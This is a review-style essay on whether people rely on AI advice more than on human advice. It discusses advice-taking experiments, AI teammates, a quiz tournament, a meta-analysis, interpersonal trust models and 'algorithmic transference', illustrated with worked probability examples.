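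ChatGPT and the students gave different estimates, so this was not a source-label experiment. But their average accuracy was almost the same, so better advice can hardly explain why students gave ChatGPT's estimates nearly twice the weight they gave their peers'. The students' own first estimates were about 71% accurate, roughly as good as the advice, so it would have been reasonable to weight their own estimate and the advice equally. They came close to doing this with ChatGPT, but gave their peers' advice unusually little weight. Much of what looks like special reliance on AI here may be underreliance on peers.

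Even so, the extra weight people gave ChatGPT's advice was a disadvantage when the advice was poor. Fu and Hanaki estimated that good advice was more likely to improve the final answer when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a fellow student, and that bad advice was less likely to do so. This pattern would be expected if people followed ChatGPT's advice more closely but could not tell which estimates were wrong.

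### Why the human comparison can reverse a result

A simple calculation shows how the same person can appear to favour AI in one experiment and humans in the next. Suppose a student's own estimates are typically 30 points off. They expect a fellow student's to be 30 points off too, ChatGPT's 25 and a linguist's 20. If errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

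best weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

This comes to 0.50 (900 ÷ 1,800) for the fellow student, 0.59 (900 ÷ 1,525) for ChatGPT and 0.69 (900 ÷ 1,300) for the linguist. An experimenter who compares ChatGPT with the fellow student will report that people rely more on AI, while one who compares it with the linguist will report that they rely more on humans. The student applied the same rule to all three advisers, without preferring people or machines.

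Fu and Hanaki asked students in Osaka whether AI or humans would do better at the task. Students who received advice from the source they had favoured gave it more weight. Those who used ChatGPT more often in daily life did not rely on it more.

Earlier experiments partly fit this account. Fu and Hanaki cite two of them. In the first, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people were more likely to use advice labelled as AI than identical advice labelled as coming from peers. In the second, by Larkin and colleagues, people changed their decisions in medicine and finance more in response to advice from human experts than from AI. But Zheng and colleagues found no general preference for AI over peers in numerical estimates. The trust game of Klingbeil and colleagues is a clearer exception, since players preferred ChatGPT's advice even to an expert's.

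The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment compared an AI with a colleague, who was closer to a peer. Their result might not have held if a senior examiner had given the first mark.

### Showing and hiding the source of moral advice

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested whether people want a human's advice on moral questions, which have no agreed answers. They took dilemmas from letters to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. They asked GPT-4 to answer the same letters and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a guide to his style.

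The researchers randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas:

- The first group saw only the dilemma and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.
- The second group read both replies, with the source of each shown, and said which would be more useful to the letter writer. They chose the AI's reply 46.8% of the time.
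- The third group did the same without seeing the sources. They chose the AI's reply 53.7% of the time.

The large rise from the first group to the second seems to show that people lose their aversion once they see good advice from an AI, but it could come partly from the wording, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups answered different questions, and a person may find an AI's reply more useful and still want a human to advise them. For four of the dilemmas, including one about moving somebody's unattended beach gear, people favoured the AI less after reading the replies. Appiah had told these letter writers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

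The second and third groups are more directly comparable because both read the same replies and answered the same question. Showing the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points (p = 0.005).

The second group learned both that one reply came from an AI and that the other came from an expert, so either label could have changed their ratings. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the published estimates roughly separate the two effects. Showing the sources lowered the AI's average rating by about 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant, and raised the expert's by about 0.24. More of the change may therefore have come from respect for the expert than from suspicion of the AI. As in Osaka, it matters who the human is, and a reply labelled as another reader's might not have gained anything.

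In these experiments, people said which advice they preferred, and they generally found all of it good. They didn't have to act on a reply, and neither reply was wrong in a way the researchers could score. The results are evidence that people do not automatically favour AI, but they don't show whether the source affects how readily people would question bad moral advice.

### Human and AI teammates

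Other experiments concern teammates instead of advisers. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine working at a publishing company, in a team of five organising an author's book tour. The team's data analyst then moved to another project. Half the participants read that a human would take over and half that an AI would, with identical descriptions of the newcomer's skills.

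Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 compared with 4.02 on a five-point scale). They also reported less affective trust in the AI (3.58 compared with 4.02), meaning trust based on an emotional bond, such as feeling able to talk about one's difficulties. Their cognitive trust, or confidence in a teammate's competence and reliability, was almost the same for both (4.24 and 4.28).

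The researchers also tried to measure trust through behaviour and found no difference between the two analysts. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, such as dividing up the work. Leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. But a participant could choose to decide together without relying on the analyst for anything. The scores also barely correlated with participants' ratings of trust (−0.07 to −0.12). The equal scores are therefore poor evidence that people would rely equally on the two analysts.

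In Georganta and Ulfert's *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), pairs of students worked together over text chat to design a fitness app, one as the designer and the other as the software developer. Each had information that the other lacked, so they had to share it to choose the right features. In about half of the 247 pairs, the designer believed that the developer was an AI, but it was actually a student who had practised writing like a chatbot. Developers who were presented as human practised the same style, so it could not give the two groups of designers different impressions.

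The designers reported less cognitive trust in the supposed AI than in a human partner (3.95 compared with 4.25), but affective trust did not differ significantly (3.40 and 3.51). In the imagined book tour, by contrast, only affective trust was lower for the AI. Perhaps people who read a list of a teammate's skills accept that it is competent, while people who work with it have chances to doubt this. But the studies differ in too many ways to test that idea, and together they do not establish that people withhold one particular kind of trust from AI.

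The students playing the AI also trusted their partners less than developers in all-human pairs trusted theirs (3.57 compared with 3.85). Distrust of machines cannot explain this difference, because these students knew their partners were human. Pretending to be an AI, or talking with someone who believes they are dealing with one, may make the exchange less friendly for both people. This may also account for some of the designers' lower trust.

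In a second experiment with 106 teams of three, Georganta and Ulfert found no significant differences in trust between teams with a supposed AI and all-human teams. Cognitive trust in the developer was almost identical (3.93 and 3.95). Affective trust was 0.23 points lower for the AI, a larger gap than in the pairs, but with fewer teams it could be chance (p = 0.097). The experiment is therefore not strong evidence that adding a second human removes the distrust.

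In both experiments, teams scored about equally well whether or not one member was supposedly an AI. People must have used an AI's information about as effectively as a human's, even though those in pairs reported trusting it less. The task included no deliberately wrong information, so a team that believed everything its AI said would have done well. These experiments therefore could not detect overreliance.

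An experiment with chess puzzles and the design of trusses, the frameworks that support roofs and bridges, found the opposite. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, paired people with an AI but told some of them it was human. Participants accepted their teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. Both tasks involve calculation, which people may expect a computer to be good at, whereas designing an app for students and pensioners draws more on knowledge of people.

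The teammate's identity did not significantly affect how well the pairs performed, though the teammate's skill did. If people had accepted many more of the AI's mistakes but few more of its good decisions, their results should have suffered. The additional mistakes and good decisions they accepted may have roughly cancelled out, or there may have been too few to affect performance. The experiment is therefore evidence that people relied more on an AI teammate, but it does not show that they overrelied on it more.

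### Quiz teams that ignored or followed their AI

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams that had real AI members and something to win. They organised two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. For each game, teams of up to three humans drafted two AI systems, which they knew only by nickname. For some questions, the humans first agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, stated confidence and explanation, and decided on a final answer together.

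The teams got 82% of these questions right, compared with 43% for the humans' first answers and 59% for an AI chosen at random. When the humans' first answer was wrong, they failed to adopt correct help from an AI 3.9% of the time, and when it was right, wrong advice from an AI led them to change it 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that underreliance was the more common error.

The totals hide a large effect of whether either AI agreed with the humans:

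| Humans' first answer | Did an AI agree with it? | Occasions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 31 | Ignored correct help | 64.5% |
| Wrong | No | 967 | Ignored correct help | 2.0% |
| Right | Yes | 604 | Switched to a wrong answer | 0.5% |
| Right | No | 62 | Switched to a wrong answer | 12.9% |

When neither AI supported their answer, the humans nearly always gave way. This helped when they were wrong, but they also abandoned 12.9% of their right answers. That is only about eight cases out of 62, so the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 23%. In this situation they were misled at a much higher rate than they ignored help, the reverse of the overall comparison. The overall rate of 1.7% is low mostly because at least one AI so often agreed with a team that was already right.

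These rates also leave out wrong advice that teams accepted when they had no right answer of their own to give up. In about half of all cases, the humans had no first answer or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of these cases. Each wrong answer they accepted counts as overreliance in the everyday sense, but a team with no idea of the answer gains nothing by rejecting an AI's suggestion, so most of this reliance was probably sensible.

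The tournament also tested delegation. On other questions, any player, including the AI systems, could interrupt to answer, but a team lost points and its chance to answer if the interruption was wrong. Teams could respond by muting an AI for the rest of the game. After the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once.

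This resembles the reaction to visible errors that Dietvorst and colleagues described, but here it usually helped. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI systems than they would have by leaving them on. Gor and colleagues estimate that 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early, so the more common error with delegation was trusting the AI for too long. When teams muted an AI too early, they did so by almost ten questions on average.

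Unlike Fu and Hanaki's students, the players could learn from these experiences. When the two AI systems disagreed on hard questions, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the later rounds. Overreliance is likely in short experiments because people cannot tell good advice from bad. Several hours of shared work with visible results reduced that problem.

No team had a human adviser in the AI's place, so the tournament cannot show whether players would have deferred as often to two confident human specialists. It is evidence that people working with AI both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and that which error is more common depends on how the researchers count them.

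### Ratings and behaviour across many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner, such as a chatbot, a virtual person or a robot. It includes only studies in which the two partners performed equally well. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people responded less favourably to the artificial partner.

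| Response | Studies | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust, as people reported it | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, as shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Alignment with the partner, including taking advice | 22 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

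People regarded the artificial partners as clearly less competent than the human ones, even though both performed equally well. Yet they relied on and adapted to both to the same extent. In a Bayesian analysis, this behavioural result was about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For reported trust the ratio was only about three, so people may have trusted the artificial partners slightly less.

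The gap between ratings and behaviour helps explain why researchers cite the same experiment for opposite conclusions. Fu and Hanaki list Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study as an example of algorithm aversion, which fits the radiologists' ratings. Gor and colleagues cite it as an example of physicians relying too much on AI and giving up correct diagnoses. But the study can't show that physicians gave up correct diagnoses, because they recorded no diagnosis before they saw the advice.

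The results for behavioural trust varied more between studies than chance would produce, so the average of zero may reflect preferences for AI in some settings cancelling out preferences for humans in others. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, and many used scripted systems, or people pretending to be machines, rather than current AI.

Equal average reliance could hide a difference in overreliance. For example, if half of all advice were wrong, people might follow a human on 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and an AI on 70% of the right and 50% of the wrong. They would follow each adviser 60% of the time but accept more of the AI's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues did not separate right advice from wrong, so their averages are evidence against a general tendency to rely more on AI, but weaker evidence about whether people accept more of its mistakes.

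People also seem to rate humans higher partly because they are asked to imagine an encounter. In studies where participants read about a partner, they rated artificial ones 0.71 standard deviations lower on qualities such as empathy and attention to customers' needs, but the difference disappeared in studies where participants dealt with the partner in real time (0.08 in the artificial partner's favour). The gap in judgements of responsibility was also smaller in real encounters, at 0.19 compared with 0.63 in imagined ones. Georganta and Ulfert's book tour was an imagined encounter, so it may overstate how much less the same people would trust an AI analyst after working with one for a week.

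## How trust in one person affects trust in another

If people carry trust from one AI to the next but not from one person to the next, they must judge each new human colleague on that colleague's own record. Psychology experiments without AI have found that people do this only partly. They also judge a stranger by whom the stranger resembles and is friends with. Knowing the stranger's own record weakens these influences but does not always remove them.

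### What people judge when they trust someone

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on a model of trust between people at work, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). The model, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that this person will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Being able to predict someone's actions isn't enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, an employee can predict the boss's reaction but won't risk bringing any.

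In the model, trust in a particular person depends on three judgements about them:

- **Ability** is skill in a specific area. Someone may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor. If a junior colleague admits a mistake, a mentor who is knowledgeable and honest but has no attachment to them might use it to help the company at the junior's expense. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company could harm the junior's career just as much.

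In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) later tested the model in a 14-month field study. Employees' trust in top management rose when their organisation introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable. The three judgements accounted statistically for the link between employees' views of the system and their trust, which supports the model but does not prove that the judgements came before the trust.

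Under the model, some kinds of trust may spread more easily than others. Benevolence is an attachment to one particular person, so one colleague's kindness is little reason to expect kindness from the next. Ability often comes from training shared across a profession, so one incompetent surveyor might reasonably lead a client to question the competence of others. Mayer and colleagues did not test whether trust spreads this way, but the possibility matters for overreliance because people who follow an adviser's wrong answer have usually misjudged the adviser's ability.

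Georganta and Ulfert applied the distinction between cognitive and affective trust to human and AI teammates. The distinction comes from McAllister's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995), which tested it with data from 194 managers and professionals. However, Legood and colleagues (2023) advise researchers against using McAllister's definitions and scales for affective trust, because these do not separate feelings from beliefs well enough. This is another reason to be cautious about Georganta and Ulfert's mixed results.

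### Trust before there is a record

When people have to decide whether to trust someone they know nothing about, they rely on generalised trust, which is how trustworthy they expect strangers to be. Rotter (1967) built a widely used questionnaire to measure it, with statements about whether it is wise to be cautious with strangers and whether parents usually keep their promises. Mayer and colleagues point out that Rotter's definition of interpersonal trust could apply to trust in a specific person, but his questionnaire measures something closer to a personality trait.

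They call this trait the propensity to trust, and propose that it matters most before someone has any information about the other person. It may also affect how people interpret ambiguous information later. Suppose a manager treats one employee generously but is dishonest with everyone else. The employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but may wonder when the manager will be dishonest with her too. Whether she trusts the manager then depends partly on how trusting she is in general.

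Researchers still disagree about how to measure generalised trust. In one recent method, they ask people how far they would trust each of several strangers, shown only as faces, in several areas of life, then average the answers. Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024), in *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, gave 5,001 American adults versions of this test with different faces, some of them computer-generated. The choice of faces barely affected how well the test worked. This suggests that people bring a fairly stable level of trust to strangers, even if they trust some faces more than others.

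Pearson and colleagues' questionnaire about people measured generalised trust. Rotter suggested that people form this kind of trust by extrapolating from their early experiences of trusting others. If so, everyone's attitude to strangers already includes trust carried over from other people.

### Strangers who look like someone familiar

*Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust* (FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trust also passes from one person to another. Participants repeatedly played a trust game like that of Klingbeil and colleagues, but without advice, and learned which of three partners they could trust. They then chose partners for another game from a set of unfamiliar faces. The researchers had made each new face by blending a stranger's face with an original partner's, but did not tell the participants.

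Participants preferred strangers who resembled the trustworthy partner and avoided those who resembled the untrustworthy one. Both tendencies weakened as the resemblance decreased, until participants responded to a stranger as they did to a face with no useful resemblance. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment.

This gradient is typical of stimulus generalisation, in which a learned response to one thing extends to similar things. A dog that has learned to expect food after one bell will also respond to a bell of nearly the same pitch. Popular Science reports that participants did not realise resemblance was guiding their choices, and that FeldmanHall thinks the process could be closely related to implicit bias.

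The experiment shows that both trust and distrust can spread between people who have only their looks in common. Conditions were ideal for this because participants had no record, recommendation or conversation to go on, so even a weak influence could decide their choice. They were also judging whether a partner would share money, which depends more on honesty or generosity than on expertise.

Looks are a bad basis for judging trustworthiness. In research by Wilson and Eckel, described in Rice Magazine's *The Appearance of Trust*, people saw photographs of players from an earlier trust experiment and earned money for correctly predicting who had been trustworthy. They rarely did better than chance, and stereotypes influenced their guesses.

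People rely much less on a partner's looks when they know how that partner has behaved in the past. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) found that players gave 42% more money to partners with trustworthy-looking faces when they had only the face to judge by, but only 6% more when they also had information about the partner's reputation. The experiment did not measure transfer directly, because the faces looked trustworthy in general and did not resemble a particular earlier partner. But if knowing a partner's record also weakens the effect of resemblance this much, transfer based on looks should matter mainly at the start of a relationship.

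### Strangers with untrustworthy friends

People may also judge a stranger by the stranger's friends. For *Similarity Among Friends Serves as a Social Prior*, Schwyck and colleagues (2024) told 80 students that they were joining an online gaming community, although a computer controlled all the other players. In each round, a student had $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner returned some of the total. Trustworthy partners returned half on average, or $1.50 for each dollar sent, while untrustworthy partners returned 5%, or 15 cents.

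The students first played ten rounds with each of four partners and learned what they were like. They then met 12 new partners, whose profiles showed their friends in the community, including some people from the first part of the game. The computer set the new partners' behaviour independently of their friends', so a friend's record did not help predict it, but the students could not know this in advance.

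| Partner's known friend | First offer to a new partner | Average offer to a consistently trustworthy partner | Average offer to a trustworthy but erratic partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.65 | $3.04 | $2.81 |
| Trustworthy | $2.71 | $3.09 | $2.40 |
| Untrustworthy | $2.32 | $2.83 | $2.32 |

An untrustworthy friend lowered the first offer by 33 cents, about an eighth, compared with having no known friend. A trustworthy friend made no significant difference. So distrust spread from one person to another here, but trust did not. The spread of trust matters more for overreliance, because people accept wrong advice when they trust too much.

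Direct experience did not seem to fully correct the students' first impressions. In the second column of offers, partners who were reliable throughout still received 21 cents less per round if they had an untrustworthy friend. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.041), and it averages all ten rounds, including the first, when students had no experience of the partner. Students were also less willing to team up with these partners for a future puzzle game.

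When a partner was consistently untrustworthy, students ignored the friend's record. Erratic partners received much less if they had a trustworthy friend than if their friends were unknown, which is harder to explain. Schwyck and colleagues suggest that students expected more of someone with a trustworthy friend and reacted more strongly when that person returned little. They had planned the comparisons involving erratic partners as exploratory, and each student met only one partner of each exact type, so the result needs repeating.

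After the games, the students took a surprise memory test on who had been friends with whom. They were especially likely to misremember two people as friends if the two had behaved alike. People therefore expect friends to be similar and also misremember similar people as friends, which could cause distrust of one person to spread to more people.

### Groups and individuation

People can transfer trust from one person to a stranger when the two look alike or share a friend. They also transfer trust through groups, as when a patient who has had several careless dentists becomes wary of dentists in general. The alternative is individuation, which means judging someone by their own record and traits.

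Fiske and Neuberg (1990) argued in *A Continuum of Impression Formation* that these are two ends of one process. People first place a stranger in a category, such as "accountant" or "teenager", almost automatically. If the stranger doesn't matter to them, they stop there. Otherwise they check whether the stranger's particular traits fit the category. If the fit is poor, they look for a better category, such as "the kind of accountant who works for charities". They build an impression trait by trait only when no category fits well.

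Individuating someone takes time and attention, so people need a reason to do it. One of the strongest is depending on that person for something they want. The theory therefore predicts more individuation between teammates who need each other to succeed than between strangers who exchange a single piece of advice. It also suggests that a reputation reduced the influence of faces so much in the trust games because players had money at stake and specific information to use. But the theory describes tendencies, and people under pressure may still rely on a category even when they have better information.

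### An example with two accountants

Suppose a shop owner dismisses her accountant for being careless with her tax returns, then meets a second accountant. How much should the first accountant's carelessness lower her trust in the second?

Before any of this, she thought it equally likely that carelessness was rare among accountants (10% of them) or common (50%). This gave any one accountant a 30% chance of being careless. The discovery makes the pessimistic view five times as likely as the optimistic one, because a careless accountant is five times as easy to come across if half of them are careless. The chance that the second accountant is careless is now:

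(5/6 × 50%) + (1/6 × 10%) ≈ 43%

The shop owner has good reason to be somewhat warier of the second accountant, although he has done nothing wrong. As she learns more about him, the first accountant should have less influence on her judgment. Suppose a friend recommends him, but the friend can't always tell careful accountants from careless ones and would recommend 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones. Or suppose the shop owner checks three of his past returns and finds no errors, where a careless accountant makes an error in half of their returns and a careful one in 5%.

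| What she knows about the second accountant | Chance he is careless, after the bad experience | Chance he is careless, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only his profession | 43% | 30% | 13 points |
| A friend recommends him | 28% | 18% | 10 points |
| Three past returns without errors | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

The recommendation helps less than the returns because the friend is a poor judge of accountants. The shop owner may trust the friend's benevolence completely, but a useful recommendation also requires the ability to tell good accountants from bad ones. Mayer and colleagues expect third-party information to matter most early in a relationship, when it can show whether someone has dealt honestly with others. Direct experience gradually becomes more important, especially for judging benevolence.

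Other details should change how much distrust she carries over. If both accountants work for the same firm and the errors came from its procedures, she has more reason to worry than the table suggests. She has less reason if the first accountant made his mistakes while seriously ill. If he stole from her, he lacked integrity, and the second accountant's examination results would do little to reassure her. Her judgement should not change if the second accountant looks like the first, but FeldmanHall and colleagues' results suggest that it might.

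Her earlier experience of accountants matters too. If she had dealt with hundreds and was already sure that 30% were careless, she would learn nothing about the profession from one more careless accountant, and her estimate of the chance that the second was careless would stay at 30%. People who have met few members of a group can reasonably conclude more about the group from one of them.

Transfer is therefore a mistake only when people give an earlier person's behaviour more weight than it deserves, or keep giving it weight after they have better information. The students in Schwyck and colleagues' study may have kept giving it weight with consistently trustworthy partners, though the remaining gap of 21 cents was small.

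### Whether people can trust a machine

These models describe trust between people, and some philosophers deny that they can apply to machines. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, genuine trust requires a relationship in which the trusted party can act from goodwill or respond to a commitment. On this view, an AI has no such motives, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but can't trust it. Some go further and call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", or warn that speaking of it is dangerous.

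In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) distinguished trust from reliance by arguing that only failed trust can amount to betrayal. The philosopher Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this view, a chatbot that misinforms a user may disappoint the user but does not betray them. If anyone has betrayed the user, it is the people who built or sold the chatbot.

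Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat an AI as something they can trust is a separate question from whether it can deserve this kind of trust. They cite evidence that people apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In one study, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is weaker support than it may seem, because people also say they trust a ladder or their brakes without crediting either with good intentions. A ladder would be a harder comparison than the moon because people rely on it to do a job.

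But the reply holds without that evidence. Expecting an AI to give correct answers is enough to make someone follow a wrong one, whether or not philosophers call that expectation trust. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", which depends on how people see the other party rather than on what it is.

The philosophical argument is still useful in practice. If people rely on an AI mostly for its ability and do not look for benevolence in it, they have one less way to tell two systems apart. They could not distinguish two equally competent chatbots by which one cares about their success, as they may do with two equally competent colleagues.

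### A difference of degree

People carry trust and distrust from one person to another, so the proposed explanation of overreliance fails if it claims they do this only with AI. A weaker version may still hold, because people may tell individual humans apart more readily than individual AI systems. Experience with one AI would then affect expectations of the next more strongly, or for longer, than experience with one person affects expectations of another.

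If the shop owner were certain that 30% of accountants were careless, hiring a careless one would not change her estimate of the chance that the next would be careless too. If she instead believed there was a 30% chance that all accountants were careless and a 70% chance that all were careful, a single careless one would raise her estimate for the next from 30% to 100%. Someone could reason in the same way about people and AI systems but assume that AI systems are more alike than people are.

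None of these experiments gave participants an AI partner, so they cannot show that people do this. That requires experiments in which people have the same experience with either an AI or a human and then meet a second partner of the same kind.

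## How judgements of one AI system spread to other AI systems

Several teams have tested how people's impression of one AI or person changes what they expect of the next. In most of these experiments, the first AI or person did something wrong, and the researchers measured how far the bad impression spread. Overreliance would come from the opposite case, in which a good impression leads people to trust the next AI more than its performance justifies.

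### The trust-transfer account

The trust-transfer account explains overreliance on AI in five steps:

1. People treat AI systems as one category.
2. Experience with one system changes what they expect of the category.
3. They start from this expectation when they meet a new AI.
4. If the expectation is too high, they accept mistakes that they would otherwise have questioned.
5. They begin to judge human advisers individually sooner, so they make this error less often with people.

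The account combines ideas from several groups of researchers. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, argued that people see algorithms as more alike than people are, and therefore generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. The idea that people bring expectations from familiar technology to a new AI comes from trust transfer theory. The link between high expectations and accepting an AI's mistakes depends on the general finding that trust contributes to reliance. The claim that people see human advisers as individuals sooner than they do AI advisers extends Fiske and Neuberg's theory of impressions, which was only about people.

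Pearson and colleagues do not use this account to explain why, in their study of real and computer-generated faces, participants with favourable attitudes to AI in general did worse when they had AI guidance. They compare the result to earlier work on fingerprint examiners, in which those who used an automated matching system more often also trusted it more and made worse decisions. The examiners built up trust in that system by using it, so their trust need not have come from other systems. Pearson and colleagues also did not ask which AI systems their participants had used or how well these had worked, so it is unknown where the favourable attitudes came from.

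Trust transfer theory began in research on marketing and online shopping. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that people use their trust in a related brand, institution or technology as a shortcut when deciding whether to trust something unfamiliar. Someone who trusts the internet, their phone and their search engine may therefore be willing to rely on a chatbot before trying it. Sun and colleagues used the theory as background for a new questionnaire about trust in generative AI, which they developed with surveys in China and the United States. They did not test whether their respondents' trust had come from older technology.

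The theory covers two kinds of transfer, which have different implications for overreliance. In the first, trust transfers through a known connection, as when a person trusts a chatbot because the company that made it also makes their reliable phone. This can be sensible if the same engineers or quality checks are behind both products. In the second, a person may trust a medical AI because a chatbot from an unrelated company once gave them good recipes. The trust-transfer account depends on this second kind, in which the two systems have little in common except that both are AI.

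### Failures of algorithms and failures of people

Longoni and colleagues found that one algorithm's failure lowers expectations of other algorithms more than one person's failure lowers expectations of other people. They called this effect algorithmic transference. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government benefits.

In the first study, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had recalculated her needs and cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) employed by Kentucky was to also make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

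The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person (p = 0.01). Longoni and colleagues found a similar half-point gap with other news stories in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 and 4.30) and among people who had trained or worked in technology (5.30 and 4.78). When they included companies in the comparison, participants who had read about a failure gave another algorithm 5.14, another person 4.46 and another brand 4.21, so the greater spread does not apply to all non-human entities.

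However, these studies had no group that rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure. Participants might have expected algorithms to miscalculate benefits more often than people do even if they had never heard of Tammy Dobbs. In later studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, which should have brought expectations of algorithms and people closer together. The gap remained (5.44 and 4.77 among 502 participants), but they did not say whether algorithms or people had made those errors.

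Two of their other results also suggest that people disliked algorithms in these roles for reasons unrelated to the earlier failure. In a study of 201 parents and expectant parents, those who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits from a state that used an algorithm. The gap was 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and the belief that the second algorithm would make mistakes accounted for only 0.31 points of it. In another study, participants trusted a police department 1.50 points less if it used an algorithm rather than a person to prevent child abuse, and the same belief accounted for only 0.36 points.

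### Why algorithms may seem alike

Longoni and colleagues use outgroup homogeneity to explain why people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to see members of a group you don't belong to as more alike than members of your own. For example, a tourist may talk about what "the locals" think while knowing how much people disagree at home.

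The study of 502 people tested this explanation. Participants agreed more strongly that algorithms doing this kind of work are alike (5.60 out of 7) than that people doing it are alike (4.46). This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm or person would fail, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The gap did not depend on participants' scores in a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

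Another experiment, with 403 people, provides stronger evidence because the researchers varied how similar the algorithms or people seemed. Some participants read that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms (or people) making these decisions had very little in common.

| | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about similarity | 5.28 | 4.39 |
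| Told that they had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The extra information made participants more optimistic about the algorithm, almost as optimistic as they were about the person, while their expectations of the person hardly changed. The interaction was significant (p = 0.012). This partly answers the objection about the missing comparison group. If participants had simply believed that algorithms were bad at calculating benefits, learning that algorithms differ should not have made them more optimistic about the next one. However, the message told participants outright that it would be hard to group the algorithms together, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

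Human oversight had an even larger effect. Participants rated the chance of a wrong decision at 5.39 when a second algorithm would make the final decision, but only 4.30 when it would assist a person who made the decision. The rating for a second person working alone was 4.60. Longoni and colleagues concluded that oversight eliminates algorithmic transference, but there is a simpler explanation. A person who checks an algorithm's work can catch its mistakes, so participants could have given a lower rating even if they distrusted the algorithm just as much as before.

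How far a failure affected judgements of others also depended on people's discomfort with new technology. Among 400 participants, only those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of this discomfort generalized significantly more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. The average score was 3.41, so many participants were below this threshold. People who are comfortable with technology may be the most willing to rely on AI, but one algorithm's failure seems less likely to make them wary of others.

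### What follows if AI systems seem alike

If people see AI systems as uniform, good impressions should spread between them as well as bad ones. Suppose somebody expects an adviser to be right 70% of the time, then finds over long experience that one particular adviser is right 90% of the time. Their expectation of the next adviser of the same kind should be:

expected accuracy = 70% + s × (90% − 70%)

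Here s is the similarity between advisers of the same kind, measured as the correlation between their accuracies. If s is 0, one adviser's record doesn't help predict the next adviser's accuracy, and if s is 1, all advisers of that kind are equally accurate. The table uses invented values of s, 0.8 for AI systems and 0.2 for people.

| First adviser's accuracy | Expected accuracy of the next AI | Expected accuracy of the next person |
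|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 50% | 54% | 66% |

Suppose the first adviser was right 90% of the time, but the next is right only 60% of the time. The person will overestimate the new adviser's accuracy by 26 percentage points if it is an AI and by 14 if it is a human.

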